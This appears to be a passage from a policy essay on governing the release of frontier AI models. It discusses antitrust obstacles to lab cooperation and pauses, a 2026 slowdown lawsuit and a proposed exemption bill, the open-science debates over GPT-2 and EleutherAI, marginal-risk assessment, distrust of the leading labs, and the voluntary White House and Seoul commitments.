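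No one has shown that the law deterred anyone between 2020 and 2022. The evidence that supporters of an exemption usually cite, where dated, comes from later. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, written by people who helped develop a proposed exemption, cites a 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, which predicted that cautious company lawyers would prevent most cooperation between ordinary employees of rival labs. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes a submission, which it dates to 2024, in which Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on what cooperation the law allowed.

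Some people at OpenAI probably knew about the legal issue earlier. Hua and Belfield list the 2019 paper by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked there, among earlier research on AI strategy and competition law. Knowing about the risk doesn't mean OpenAI dropped any plan because of it. OpenAI had also promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first. It was evidently willing to make some promises not to compete, though a promise by one company is legally safer than an agreement between several.

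Legal advice is usually confidential, so a company might have abandoned an agreement without telling the public why. A simpler explanation is that the developers who favoured openness would probably have rejected an agreement to withhold weights even if their lawyers had approved it. Competition law could have prevented an agreement among the closed labs, but such an agreement would not have stopped the open releases of 2022.

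### The Frontier Model Forum

The evidence that competition law limits cooperation is stronger for later years. The leading US developers now work together through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit founded in 2023 whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI, is not a member, nor are any start-ups.

The Forum has a fund for independent safety research, and in March 2025 it announced a voluntary agreement for members to share information. Few details of that agreement are public. Felstead considers the Forum useful for agreeing on general principles, speaking jointly about policy and sharing some information, but thinks laboratories would need to deal with each other directly for deeper technical cooperation or binding commitments.

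In distillation, a developer sends many queries to a competitor's model and trains its own model on the answers. American companies have accused Chinese labs of doing this on an industrial scale. According to Just Security, Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified that its members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to detect distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it at all.

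This is better evidence of deterrence than a company's complaint that the law prevents it from slowing down, because a company that keeps releasing models might blame competition law when it simply does not want to wait. The Forum's members lose business to distillation, so they have a commercial reason to fight it together. If they still limit their cooperation, legal advice is a plausible explanation. Even Just Security's contributors, who favour an exemption, accept that competition and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation.

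### Agreements to pause

In 2026 Felstead examined a more ambitious form of cooperation, in which labs would jointly pause development of their most powerful models. In February of that year, Anthropic had dropped its own promise to pause. It raised the idea of a joint pause a few months later, and expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

Felstead tested the idea on a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers test models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, which stop work on similar models. The developers investigate and fix the problem, and resume work once the model meets agreed safety thresholds.

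The legal risk depends on how firmly the developers commit. If each one decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement for a court to condemn, but a court may treat a contract between them as an illegal limit on output. Alaga and Schuett also describe a version in which each developer separately hires the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead finds this easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another's work.

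The table combines his analysis with that of Hua and Belfield.

| Arrangement | Who makes the decision | Competition-law risk |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's own policy | The developer | Low |
| A conference or journal rule | The conference or journal | Low |
| Voluntary guidance from an industry body | Each developer | Usually low, if the process is open |
| Separate contracts with a shared auditor | The auditor | Intermediate |
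| An agreement between rivals to withhold or pause | The rivals together | High |

Felstead points out that an effective pause would need firm commitments, notification, verification and consequences for breaches. The same features would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were. Anyone trying to make the 2022 release norms binding would have faced the same problem, because clear duties and penalties would have made the norms easier to challenge in court as well as easier to enforce.

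### The September 2026 slowdown call and *Buist v. Anthropic*

In September 2026 the legal risk led to a lawsuit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for AI companies to slow down. He wrote that government mediation would help and that the companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for some conversations about safety. Two days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not intend to wait for an exemption or new legislation. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

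On 18 September 2026, four consumers filed a class action, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, in a federal court in California. They accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). They alleged that this reduced the value of their AI subscriptions (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). They asked for triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

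The plaintiffs relied on press reports and the executives' public statements, and had no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They argued that the companies had "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" an unlawful agreement. They did not claim that the executives' safety concerns were fake, or object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or government agencies for regulation.

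No judge had considered these arguments when Stan described them. The plaintiffs would need to prove that the companies had agreed to restrict their products and that subscribers were harmed as a result. The public statements are weak evidence of such an agreement, because executives can agree that slowing down would be wise without agreeing to do it. Lehane's confirmation that the companies were working together is stronger evidence, but they may have been working on safety tests or proposals for legislation.

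Even a weak lawsuit could discourage cooperation. The plaintiffs used Amodei's remark about needing a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence of intent. A cautious lawyer might advise executives to stop discussing the legal problem in public, which would make it harder for everyone else to see what the companies were planning.

The suit also gives the legal explanation more support than it had in 2022. Rival developers faced a lawsuit within days of merely discussing a slowdown in public. But by 2026 they had many paying customers who could claim to have lost money, and the market for language models had been much smaller four years earlier. The suit therefore cannot show how much legal risk developers saw in 2022.

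### The proposed exemption

On 23 July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill to reduce this risk, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, with a companion bill in the House. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Schiff's office, presents the bill mainly as a defence against distillation by foreign labs. Google is the only leading AI developer among the listed supporters.

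The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would cover much more than distillation. The bill would let companies share information about certain security risks and agree to delay or limit the "release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI to reduce those risks. They would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before an agreed delay, describing the risk and the planned restriction, but would not need its approval.

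The exemption would cover six kinds of risk, including help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; loss of human control over an AI system; and the theft or military use of AI by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. An agreement not to publish the weights of a powerful model might qualify, since those countries could otherwise download it. But the bill does not mention spam, fraud or harassment, which were among the main concerns of the 2022 proposals. An agreement to withhold a model for those reasons alone would probably still be open to challenge under existing law.

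If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that reducing a covered risk was their "exclusive purpose". Only an insubstantial part of their conduct could serve another purpose. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the risks overall, even if the companies had meant well.

These conditions are demanding, but the bill has weaknesses. Its protection for sharing information expressly excludes price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts. It lists no such exclusions for agreements to delay a model, so the exclusive-purpose test would be the main limit on them. Because the Justice Department would have to keep the companies' notices secret, customers and smaller competitors might not learn that the largest developers had agreed to delay a product.

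Congress had not enacted an exemption when the *Buist* plaintiffs sued, although senators had secured a narrow one in the annual defence policy bill earlier that year, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

Supporters argue that the existing ways to get legal reassurance are too slow. A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for an advisory opinion, but an answer often takes months. In late 2024 the two agencies also withdrew their general 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and they have since asked the public about replacing them. The Trump administration promised in April 2026 to help companies coordinate against distillation, but according to Just Security, the agencies had still issued no guidance on AI security risks after the bill was introduced.

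The contributors cite cybersecurity as a precedent. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyber threats. Uncertainty remained, and Congress passed an exemption the following year. The new bill borrows much of that law's wording. But sharing a warning about a security flaw does not usually leave customers with fewer products, while an agreement to delay a model does. The precedent therefore supports the bill's protection for shared information much better than its protection for joint delays.

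Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption from antitrust law, although many wanted guidance from the agencies. The Chamber, a business lobby, did not name the experts or say how many it had asked, so their answers are a collection of opinions rather than a survey. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought technology would soon make any rules Congress wrote obsolete, whereas agencies could easily change their guidance. A third wanted the government to regulate AI in advance, arguing that the major developers had already shown they would not put safety first.

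One expert also objected to letting regulators excuse a loss of competition because an agreement improves safety, arguing that companies and politicians will then ask for the same treatment for other social goals. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, question the companies' motives more directly, calling their request for an exemption "a ruse".

Guidance would be enough for many kinds of cooperation, such as sharing test methods or warning competitors about a vulnerability, but it would give less protection to an agreement to withhold a model. The Justice Department and the FTC can promise not to sue, but they cannot stop consumers or state attorneys general from suing. *Buist* is a private case, so a favorable letter from the Justice Department would not have prevented it. Supporters of legislation therefore have the better argument about firm agreements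 between rivals.

An exemption would only permit companies to cooperate, so any developer could still refuse to join. An American exemption would also not protect companies with customers in the EU from Article 101.

Felstead would rather have Congress require developers to stop work when a model reaches a dangerous threshold. This would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring with their competitors. He calls it the cleanest solution, but also the least likely in the near term.

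## Open-science objections and distrust of the leading labs

Even if competition law had clearly allowed developers to bind one another, many researchers would have opposed the result. Some thought it wrong to withhold models like GPT-3 at all, while others could accept restrictions, but not from OpenAI, Google or a research centre at Stanford. Many people objected both to the restrictions and to who set them, but these objections call for different remedies. Someone who thinks a norm is too restrictive might accept it with a higher threshold or better access for researchers, but someone who distrusts the people in charge wants other people to decide, and may want stricter rules than the labs would write.

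### The dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and withheld the full model, citing the risk of spam and fake news. In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), the Stanford researcher Hugh Zhang argued that secrecy is the wrong defence against a technology that deceives people. In his view, society has to restrict access to destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, because knowing about them does not protect anyone. But people who know about Photoshop are less likely to be fooled by a fake photograph. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people then knew this was possible.

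Zhang also thought GPT-2 was too weak to be dangerous. In a story OpenAI picked to show off the model, a herd of unicorns has a single "distinctive horn" in one sentence and four horns in the next. He worried more that other labs would copy OpenAI and end the open culture that had helped the field progress so quickly.

Eric Zelikman, then a Stanford student, replied in *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019). He thought Photoshop was a poor comparison because people mostly inform one another in words and use pictures as support. He was most worried about astroturfing, or faking grassroots support. People had spotted earlier fake comments against US net neutrality rules because the comments followed nearly the same template, but GPT-2 could word every comment differently. If readers could no longer tell people from machines, websites might have to end anonymity,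 or users might trust only those they already knew, and Zelikman disliked both outcomes.

Zhang and Zelikman disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggest. Zhang accepted a short delay, provided that OpenAI committed to a release date. Zelikman wanted OpenAI to share the model with some non-profits under contract for specific research, and expected someone to publish an equivalent within months. OpenAI's staged release was close to both positions. Zelikman also called for legislation. He doubted that the field could fully regulate itself, because he thought that if something is profitable and legal, some organisation will eventually do it.

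Zhang's distinction between deceptive and destructive technologies supports more restriction now than it did in 2019. GPT-2 could only produce text that might mislead someone, but newer models can help with hacking and biology. Zhang wrote that sufficiently dangerous destructive technologies should never be easily accessible.

### EleutherAI's case for open release

EleutherAI made a fuller case for openness while trying to replicate GPT-3. *Why Release a Large Language Model?* (2021) argued that publishing such a model would do more good than harm, mainly because some safety research requires the weights. Interpretability researchers, for example, study what happens inside a model, which they cannot see through an ordinary API. Small models are not a full substitute, since some abilities appear only in large ones. EleutherAI thought that scaled-up versions of the same design might one day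 be extremely dangerous, and it wanted researchers with little money to be able to study the design before then. It was confident that models of GPT-3's size were not "world-endingly dangerous", because GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe.

This was EleutherAI's best argument, though GPT-3's record was weaker evidence for it than EleutherAI suggested. OpenAI was monitoring GPT-3 and could block users, so the absence of a catastrophe did not show what would happen once anyone could modify such a model. It was also weak evidence against smaller harms such as fraud.

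EleutherAI also argued that OpenAI had done more than 99% of the damage by publishing the GPT-3 paper. The paper showed that a developer could get GPT-3's abilities by spending more money on a known design, and several well-funded groups in the United States, China and South Korea were already doing so. EleutherAI expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to cause more than 99% of the harm, and thought nobody could keep the technology from them.

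EleutherAI was right about large companies and governments. DeepMind had a better model within seven months. EleutherAI also wrote that if volunteers with donated computing power could build such a model, "just about anyone can", but its own volunteers ran out of computing power at 20 billion parameters. Withholding the weights delayed small groups by about two years. Whether this delay was useful depends on who causes the harm. A government can train its own model for a propaganda campaign, but people who make fake sexual images of their acquaintances usually cannot train one.

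EleutherAI also thought that withholding language models would not protect public debate, because people could already manipulate it in other ways. Its co-founder Connor Leahy told VentureBeat in early 2021 that anyone who wanted to spread extremist views would find it cheaper and easier to hire a troll farm. EleutherAI called the restrictions "security through obscurity" and wanted researchers to study attacks and develop countermeasures. Leahy's comparison would weaken as models improved and got cheaper to run. A temporary restriction can also give researchers more time to develop countermeasures, if they have enough access to the models.

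EleutherAI did not want to publish everything. It said it would not release a "truly unprecedentedly large model", such as one with a quadrillion parameters (about 5,700 times as many as GPT-3), because no one could know what it might be able to do. In *EleutherAI*, an account of how the group worked, Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) also acknowledged that some research could do more harm than good if made public. The group considered its major releases carefully but could not vet every conversation in its open chat channels, so it relied on members to share information responsibly.

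EleutherAI and OpenAI therefore disagreed about where to draw the line. EleutherAI's example would have made a poor rule, because a much smaller model could be dangerous. As Liang pointed out to Potts, the number of parameters is a bad guide to what a model can do.

Meta and BigScience also wanted more researchers to study large models, but they too kept some limits. Meta required an application for access to OPT-175B, and BigScience released BLOOM under a RAIL licence. None of the three main open developers rejected all restrictions, so a compromise was at least conceivable.

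### Access without public release

The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that developers start with controlled access and publish the weights only if no substantial harm has emerged after enough time, because nobody can take published weights back. The only drawback for open science would be a delay. But a trial through an API may reveal little about harms that require changing the weights, for example to remove the model's safeguards.

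Researchers can also do much of their work without a public release. Liang and colleagues agreed that some projects, such as developing new ways to fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular purpose), require access to the weights. They suggested that a developer could keep the weights on computers it controls and let outside researchers use them there. This would also give the researchers computing power, which many academics lack.

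This kind of access depends on the developer's goodwill. Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, made this point in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a statement to a US Senate forum on AI. She said that companies regularly suspended the accounts of researchers who tested their models' limits. She also cited Minerva, a mathematics model that Google developed in 2022 but did not let mathematicians use. Some academics helped Google build another system, Baldur, on top of Minerva, and lost access when the project ended.

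Even a company that welcomes researchers can hinder their work. It may retire a model, which prevents other scientists from repeating experiments that used it. Its safety filters may also block legitimate research, such as simulations of online behavior, including abuse.

A board with the power to order access could have solved some of these problems. Stanford's proposed board had no such power, so a company could still have turned away a researcher it disliked, and EleutherAI could reasonably prefer a model that no company could withdraw.

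### The marginal-risk test

People who disagreed about openness often also disagreed about the facts. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, February 2024) proposed settling some of these disputes by measuring a model's marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to the risk that people already face from closed models, web searches and older tools. Instructions for growing a pathogen, for example, add little risk if anyone can find them on Wikipedia.

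The test has six steps. Kapoor and colleagues tried it on two kinds of misuse.

| Step | Finding flaws in software | Making fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, automate the search for flaws | Individuals and online groups target public figures and people they know |
| Assess the existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools | People already use Photoshop and face-swapping; one bot made over 100,000 images |
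| Assess existing defences | Companies use layers of security and pay people who report flaws | Platforms remove known images, but the software is widespread |
| Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with an open model | Users can adapt open models to depict a specific person, and have already harmed people |
| Consider new defences | Defenders can use the same models | Hard, because some models run on a phone or laptop |
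| State the assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | Models already released will remain in use |
| Result in February 2024 | Low marginal risk | Considerable marginal risk |

Kapoor and colleagues also applied the test to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six were incomplete. Those six had not shown that open models increased the risk, though this did not make them wrong. For biological weapons, Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which using a language model did not significantly improve people's access to the relevant information compared with using the internet alone.

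The 25 contributors included Liang and staff of EleutherAI, Hugging Face and Meta, which all release open models. Their test is still fair, because it also covers how well an API's safeguards work, so closed models are not treated as safe by default, and because it counted against open image models.

They did not present it as a complete method for deciding on a release. It does not weigh benefits against risks, cannot find dangers nobody has thought of, and does not get developers to cooperate with the platforms where the harm occurs.

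The result for software flaws is now out of date and would need a new assessment. It relied on the assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders, but AI models have since become far more capable at hacking.

In biology, the difficulty is instead choosing what to compare a model with. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested it on practical knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological risks. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model scored just 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model. Open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well, and the best models scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

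A developer can truthfully report that a new open model adds little risk while the total risk keeps growing. Compared with the Chinese models, gpt-oss-120b seems to have added little biological risk. But the three together may have added a good deal compared with a world that had no open models at this level, although a high test score does not prove that a model would help someone build a weapon. Suppose each new open model makes a certain attack 3% easier than the best existing one does. A rule that forbids adding more than 5% would permit every release, but after ten releases the attack would be 34% easier.

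The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still recommends the test, but notes that most evaluations do not compare models systematically with existing alternatives. It adds that a comparison on the day of release cannot show how much harm will follow. It cites DeepSeek's R1, whose stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical if users can get around its safeguards. Further training can weaken those safeguards. The framework therefore recommends testing again after any material change. It reserves the most intensive evaluation, including an outside audit, for open models that surpass the best closed ones.

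A binding norm could allow release only if a model's marginal risk is low. But someone would have to choose the baseline, set the limit and check the developer's results, and people who distrusted the labs would not have wanted the labs to do these things.

### Distrust of the companies

EleutherAI had attacked the companies' motives as well as their reasoning. It wrote that putting a model behind a commercial API costs a large corporation "little to nothing" but lets the company claim to have contributed to safety. EleutherAI saw many signs of "security theatre" in this practice, meaning measures that look protective but achieve little.

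The joint statement of June 2022 was open to the same suspicion, because the three companies that signed it sold API access. Companies that run APIs know a lot about how customers misuse them, so the advice could still be sound, but the signatories were defining good conduct for an industry in which they competed. Potts worried about who would prohibit misuse and how they would define it. He said that a customer might use a model to spread news about world events that the customer considered vital, and someone else might call it spam or astroturfing and demand that the provider shut it down.

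An email made public in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests that some of the suspicion was justified. On 1 October 2022, Sam Altman told the board that he wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, before Stability AI or someone else did. Altman thought this would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

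Discouraging other releases might also have served safety, but making it harder for newcomers to raise money was a commercial advantage. OpenAI did not release such a language model in 2022, and critics at the time could not have known about the email, but the email shows that a company can have competitive reasons to publish weights as well as to withhold them. *Open for Business* (2023) also criticizes open developers, finding that companies often use "open" more as an aspiration or marketing term than as a technical description. Distrust of companies is therefore not in itself an argument for open release.

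Google damaged trust in self-policing more directly. In December 2020 it fired Timnit Gebru, co-leader of its AI ethics team, after a dispute over a research paper on large language models, according to Tech Brew's *At Stanford's "foundation models" workshop, large language model debate resurfaces* (2021). Among other risks, the paper discussed how the models' carbon footprint affects marginalised communities.

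Five months later, the Partnership on AI advised research leaders to commend people who identify possible harms. Outsiders now had good reason to doubt that a company would commend someone for finding harms in technology it was investing in. Biderman later told the Senate forum that companies "actively censor" research on how AI affects society, citing a Reuters report that Google had promised to change its oversight of research after an internal revolt. One company's case does not show how every lab would behave. But a norm that relies on internal review works only if reviewers can report bad news without losing their jobs, and none of the three release proposals protected them.

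### The reception of Stanford's centre

Many researchers were also suspicious of CRFM when Stanford launched it in August 2021, even though a university might have seemed a more neutral place to develop norms. Some of them thought the new term "foundation models" distanced large language models from the recent dispute at Google, or gave them too much credit. *Has AI found a new Foundation?* (2021), by Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, describes "decidedly mixed reactions" to the launch. Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, said at the centre's own workshop that the models were "castles in the air".

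Other critics thought the centre assumed that people should use these models. Stanford HAI's announcement said the centre would build foundation models as well as study them. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, asked on Twitter, "Is 'Don't' a possible answer here?" She also wondered whether industry would listen if academics or governments gave that answer. Meredith Whittaker, a critic of the technology industry, warned that giving more people the resources to build large models could increase the power of the few companies that control those resources. Biderman told Tech Brew that industry control of research had led to doctors endorsing cigarettes in the 1950s.

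These critics wanted different things. Biderman's group was publishing the largest models it could train, while Bender wanted the field to consider not using such models at all. Both distrusted the companies, but a norm that satisfied one could easily have been unacceptable to the other.

In *Reflections on Foundation Models*, Bommasani and Liang replied that the current course of development was not inevitable and needed to change significantly. The centre had picked the name after weeks of debate and a tournament among its members. They had chosen "foundation" because a foundation is unfinished and has to be reliable, and they called the existing ones shaky. They acknowledged that a new name might obscure earlier criticism of language models, but thought it made that criticism more serious because so many applications would inherit the models' flaws.

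The field had not given the centre a mandate to set norms, and some people questioned its independence. Potts, who also worked at Stanford, said he worried about his own independence, because his students took jobs at the big technology companies, which often funded researchers. Liang answered that the centre had no product to sell and could criticise companies if necessary. He would report a serious problem with a model to the company first and go public if the company did not fix it, as security researchers do with software flaws. Potts asked what would happen if a company refused to withdraw a model in which it had invested heavily. Liang agreed that such a case would be a test, but it had not come up yet.

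Liang's view of the problem was close to his critics'. He told Potts that he was less concerned about any particular release decision than about the lack of legitimacy when each organisation decides by itself. In a comment published with the joint statement on OpenAI's website, he praised the three companies for taking a first step but called for more voices from academia, industry and civil society. He said "the legitimacy of the process" mattered as well as the result.

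He and his colleagues held their own review board to the same standard. They wanted members from different sectors, institutions and demographic groups. If developers dominated the board, they wrote, it would be unlikely to gain public trust, "and rightfully so", but a board without developers might achieve little. To them, democratising AI meant making decisions together through fair procedures, not simply giving everyone access.

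Liang and his colleagues did not explain who would appoint the board's members, and a dispute about legitimacy would probably have begun there. The people they thanked for comments on the proposal did not include Bender, Gebru or Whittaker. Liang and his colleagues may have asked them and got no answer. Still, a board made up of the people they thanked would have struggled to win over the industry's harshest critics.

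### The charge of regulatory capture in 2026

Distrust of the labs continued when they began to ask for laws. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a plan for federal legislation that included outside testing of powerful models and a government power to block risky training. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that his proposals had met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The term describes a dominant company shaping regulation to suit itself, often by supporting rules that its smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

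Sacks had complained more specifically in October about a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as a frontier system. Sacks thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but expected the bill to eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

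He had a point about the threshold, which is only about 32 times the computation OpenAI used for GPT-3. A training run of that size would cost about $34 million at the speed Meta's chips reached with OPT-175B and a February 2024 cloud price of $1.80 per chip-hour. A well-funded start-up can afford this, and newer chips make it cheaper. But many start-ups build on other companies' models and never train a large one from scratch, so "most of Silicon Valley" is probably an exaggeration. Congress could also address his complaint by raising the threshold over time, without abandoning the bill.

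The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* made the broader charge that more regulation would entrench Anthropic and undermine its competitors. It said people should be sceptical of Amodei's motives because he has so much money at stake. That is fair, but competitors who oppose regulation also have a lot of money at stake.

In an exchange on X, Amodei said that equating regulation with capture was "an overly simplified picture of the world". He pointed out that many people outside Silicon Valley see regulation as a limit on corporate power, though he did not fully endorse their view. A commentary in Lawfare noted that he had repeatedly asked for rules that spare smaller companies not working at the frontier. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes letting the government block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, while avoiding "overly broad or heavy-handed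 regulatory power".

A power to block models would also apply to Anthropic, which trains some of the most powerful ones, so the plan would be an odd way to gain an advantage. Anthropic could still benefit, because a large company can more easily pay for audits and lawyers, and a company that helps write the tests may design ones it expects to pass. Amodei's motives are a poor guide to whether a law amounts to capture, which depends on details such as the threshold, the cost of complying and the independence of the evaluators.

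Critics who share this distrust draw opposite conclusions from it. In September, Sacks had said that developers were responsible for making their technology safe and that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. If he distrusts Anthropic's influence over the rules, this is an odd remedy, because it lets Anthropic decide what is safe. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thought Trump was foolish to say that no regulation was needed, but also didn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Noah's position fits the distrust better because it calls for rules written by someone other than the companies.

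### Consensus and veto

Supporters of open science could not have stopped other developers from adopting a binding norm. OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs published their joint statement without EleutherAI, Meta or Hugging Face, and could have signed a contract with penalties in the same way, subject to competition law. But open developers could have made that contract ineffective by staying out, because it would have bound only companies that already withheld their weights and would not have kept similar models from the public.

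EleutherAI and Meta might have joined a narrower norm. EleutherAI had said publicly that it would withhold a model far beyond anything people understood, and Meta restricted its largest model. None of the three proposals named a level of capability above which developers should not publish weights, so none tested this willingness. An agreement that covered only future, much more powerful models would have required little of EleutherAI in 2022. Agreeing on how to measure capability would have been the difficult part, and researchers still measure it inconsistently.

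Distrust had a less direct effect. No developer is known to have rejected a binding rule because it distrusted Stanford or OpenAI, and Bender and Whittaker had no models to withhold or release. But their criticism made it harder for any private organisation to claim to speak for the field. The companies had products to sell, and Stanford had ties to the companies. A board with power over releases would have needed more public trust than Stanford or the companies had, whereas an advisory board could have started with a few willing developers.

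The charge of self-interest may do more to prevent binding rules now than it did in 2022. Critics then could embarrass whoever wrote a voluntary code, but they had no vote on it. A federal law needs votes in Congress and normally the president's signature, so a presidential adviser who calls a plan regulatory capture can help defeat it.

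## Voluntary commitments made to governments, 2023–2024

The proposals of 2021 and 2022 came from researchers and companies. In 2023 governments began asking developers for commitments. Leading developers made them publicly and under their own names, but the commitments were still voluntary.

### What the companies promised

On 21 July 2023, seven companies made the first set of commitments to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. All accepted the same eight commitments, three of which directly concern release.

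In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies committed to red-team every major new model within the document's scope, with people inside and outside the company trying to make the model do something dangerous. This testing would pay particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, bias, and a model's ability to copy itself. The companies also committed to protect unreleased weights from theft by outsiders or staff, and to publish a report on each significant release, covering its limitations and safety test results.

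None of the eight commitments specifies what a company must do if a model fails. The preamble says that companies have a duty to make sure their products are safe before introducing them, but it sets no standard of safety. A company could have found a serious danger, released the model anyway and kept every numbered promise. It could even have left the danger out of its report, because companies had to disclose dangerous capabilities only where doing so was responsible.

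The promise about weights was meant to prevent "unsanctioned release", such as a leak. A company could still publish its weights on purpose. This helps explain how Meta and Stability AI, which published theirs, could sign the same text as OpenAI, which did not.

The commitments were also narrow in scope. The July version applied only to models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, such as GPT-4, so it did not cover a new model that only matched GPT-4. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, note that the September version instead covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best.

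The companies intended to keep their promises until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. The text does not specify whose regulations count, so a company might argue that European or Californian law has already replaced some of the promises.

Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments to the British and South Korean governments at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. Nine of them had already signed the White House text in 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, followed by Cohere and IBM in September. The other seven were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Mistral from France, Zhipu from China, and xAI, now called SpaceXAI. 01.AI, Magic, Minimax and Nvidia joined the Seoul commitments later.

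The Seoul text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), repeats most of the White House promises and adds one about withholding models. Each company would assess a model's risks before deploying it and set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable. It would also commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not bring the risk below a threshold. No proposal from 2021 or 2022 had included this commitment.

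However, each company would set its own thresholds, with advice from its home government only "as appropriate". It had to publish them in a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The commitments have no end date, but a company may change its approach if it publicly explains why.

### The four tests again

| Text | Identified duty-holder | Check on compliance | Cost of breach | No free exit |
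|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | Passes: 16 named companies | None, beyond the companies' own reports | Publicity, perhaps legal action for deception | Fails |
| Seoul, 2024 | Passes: 20 named organisations | Partly: frameworks are public, but nobody has to review them | Publicity, perhaps legal action for deception | Fails |

Both texts pass the first test, which the proposals of 2021 and 2022 met only in part. Their weakness on the second test was known from the start. Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI agree to follow AI safety rules* (2023) noted on the day of the White House announcement that some commitments called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them accountable.

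The White House called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and said that new laws would be necessary. So it would be unfair to judge the text as a failed regulation, as it would be with the Partnership on AI's paper.

### Breaking a promise as deception

American lawyers have suggested that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could enforce these promises without a new law. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, so the agency can act against a company that breaks a public promise.

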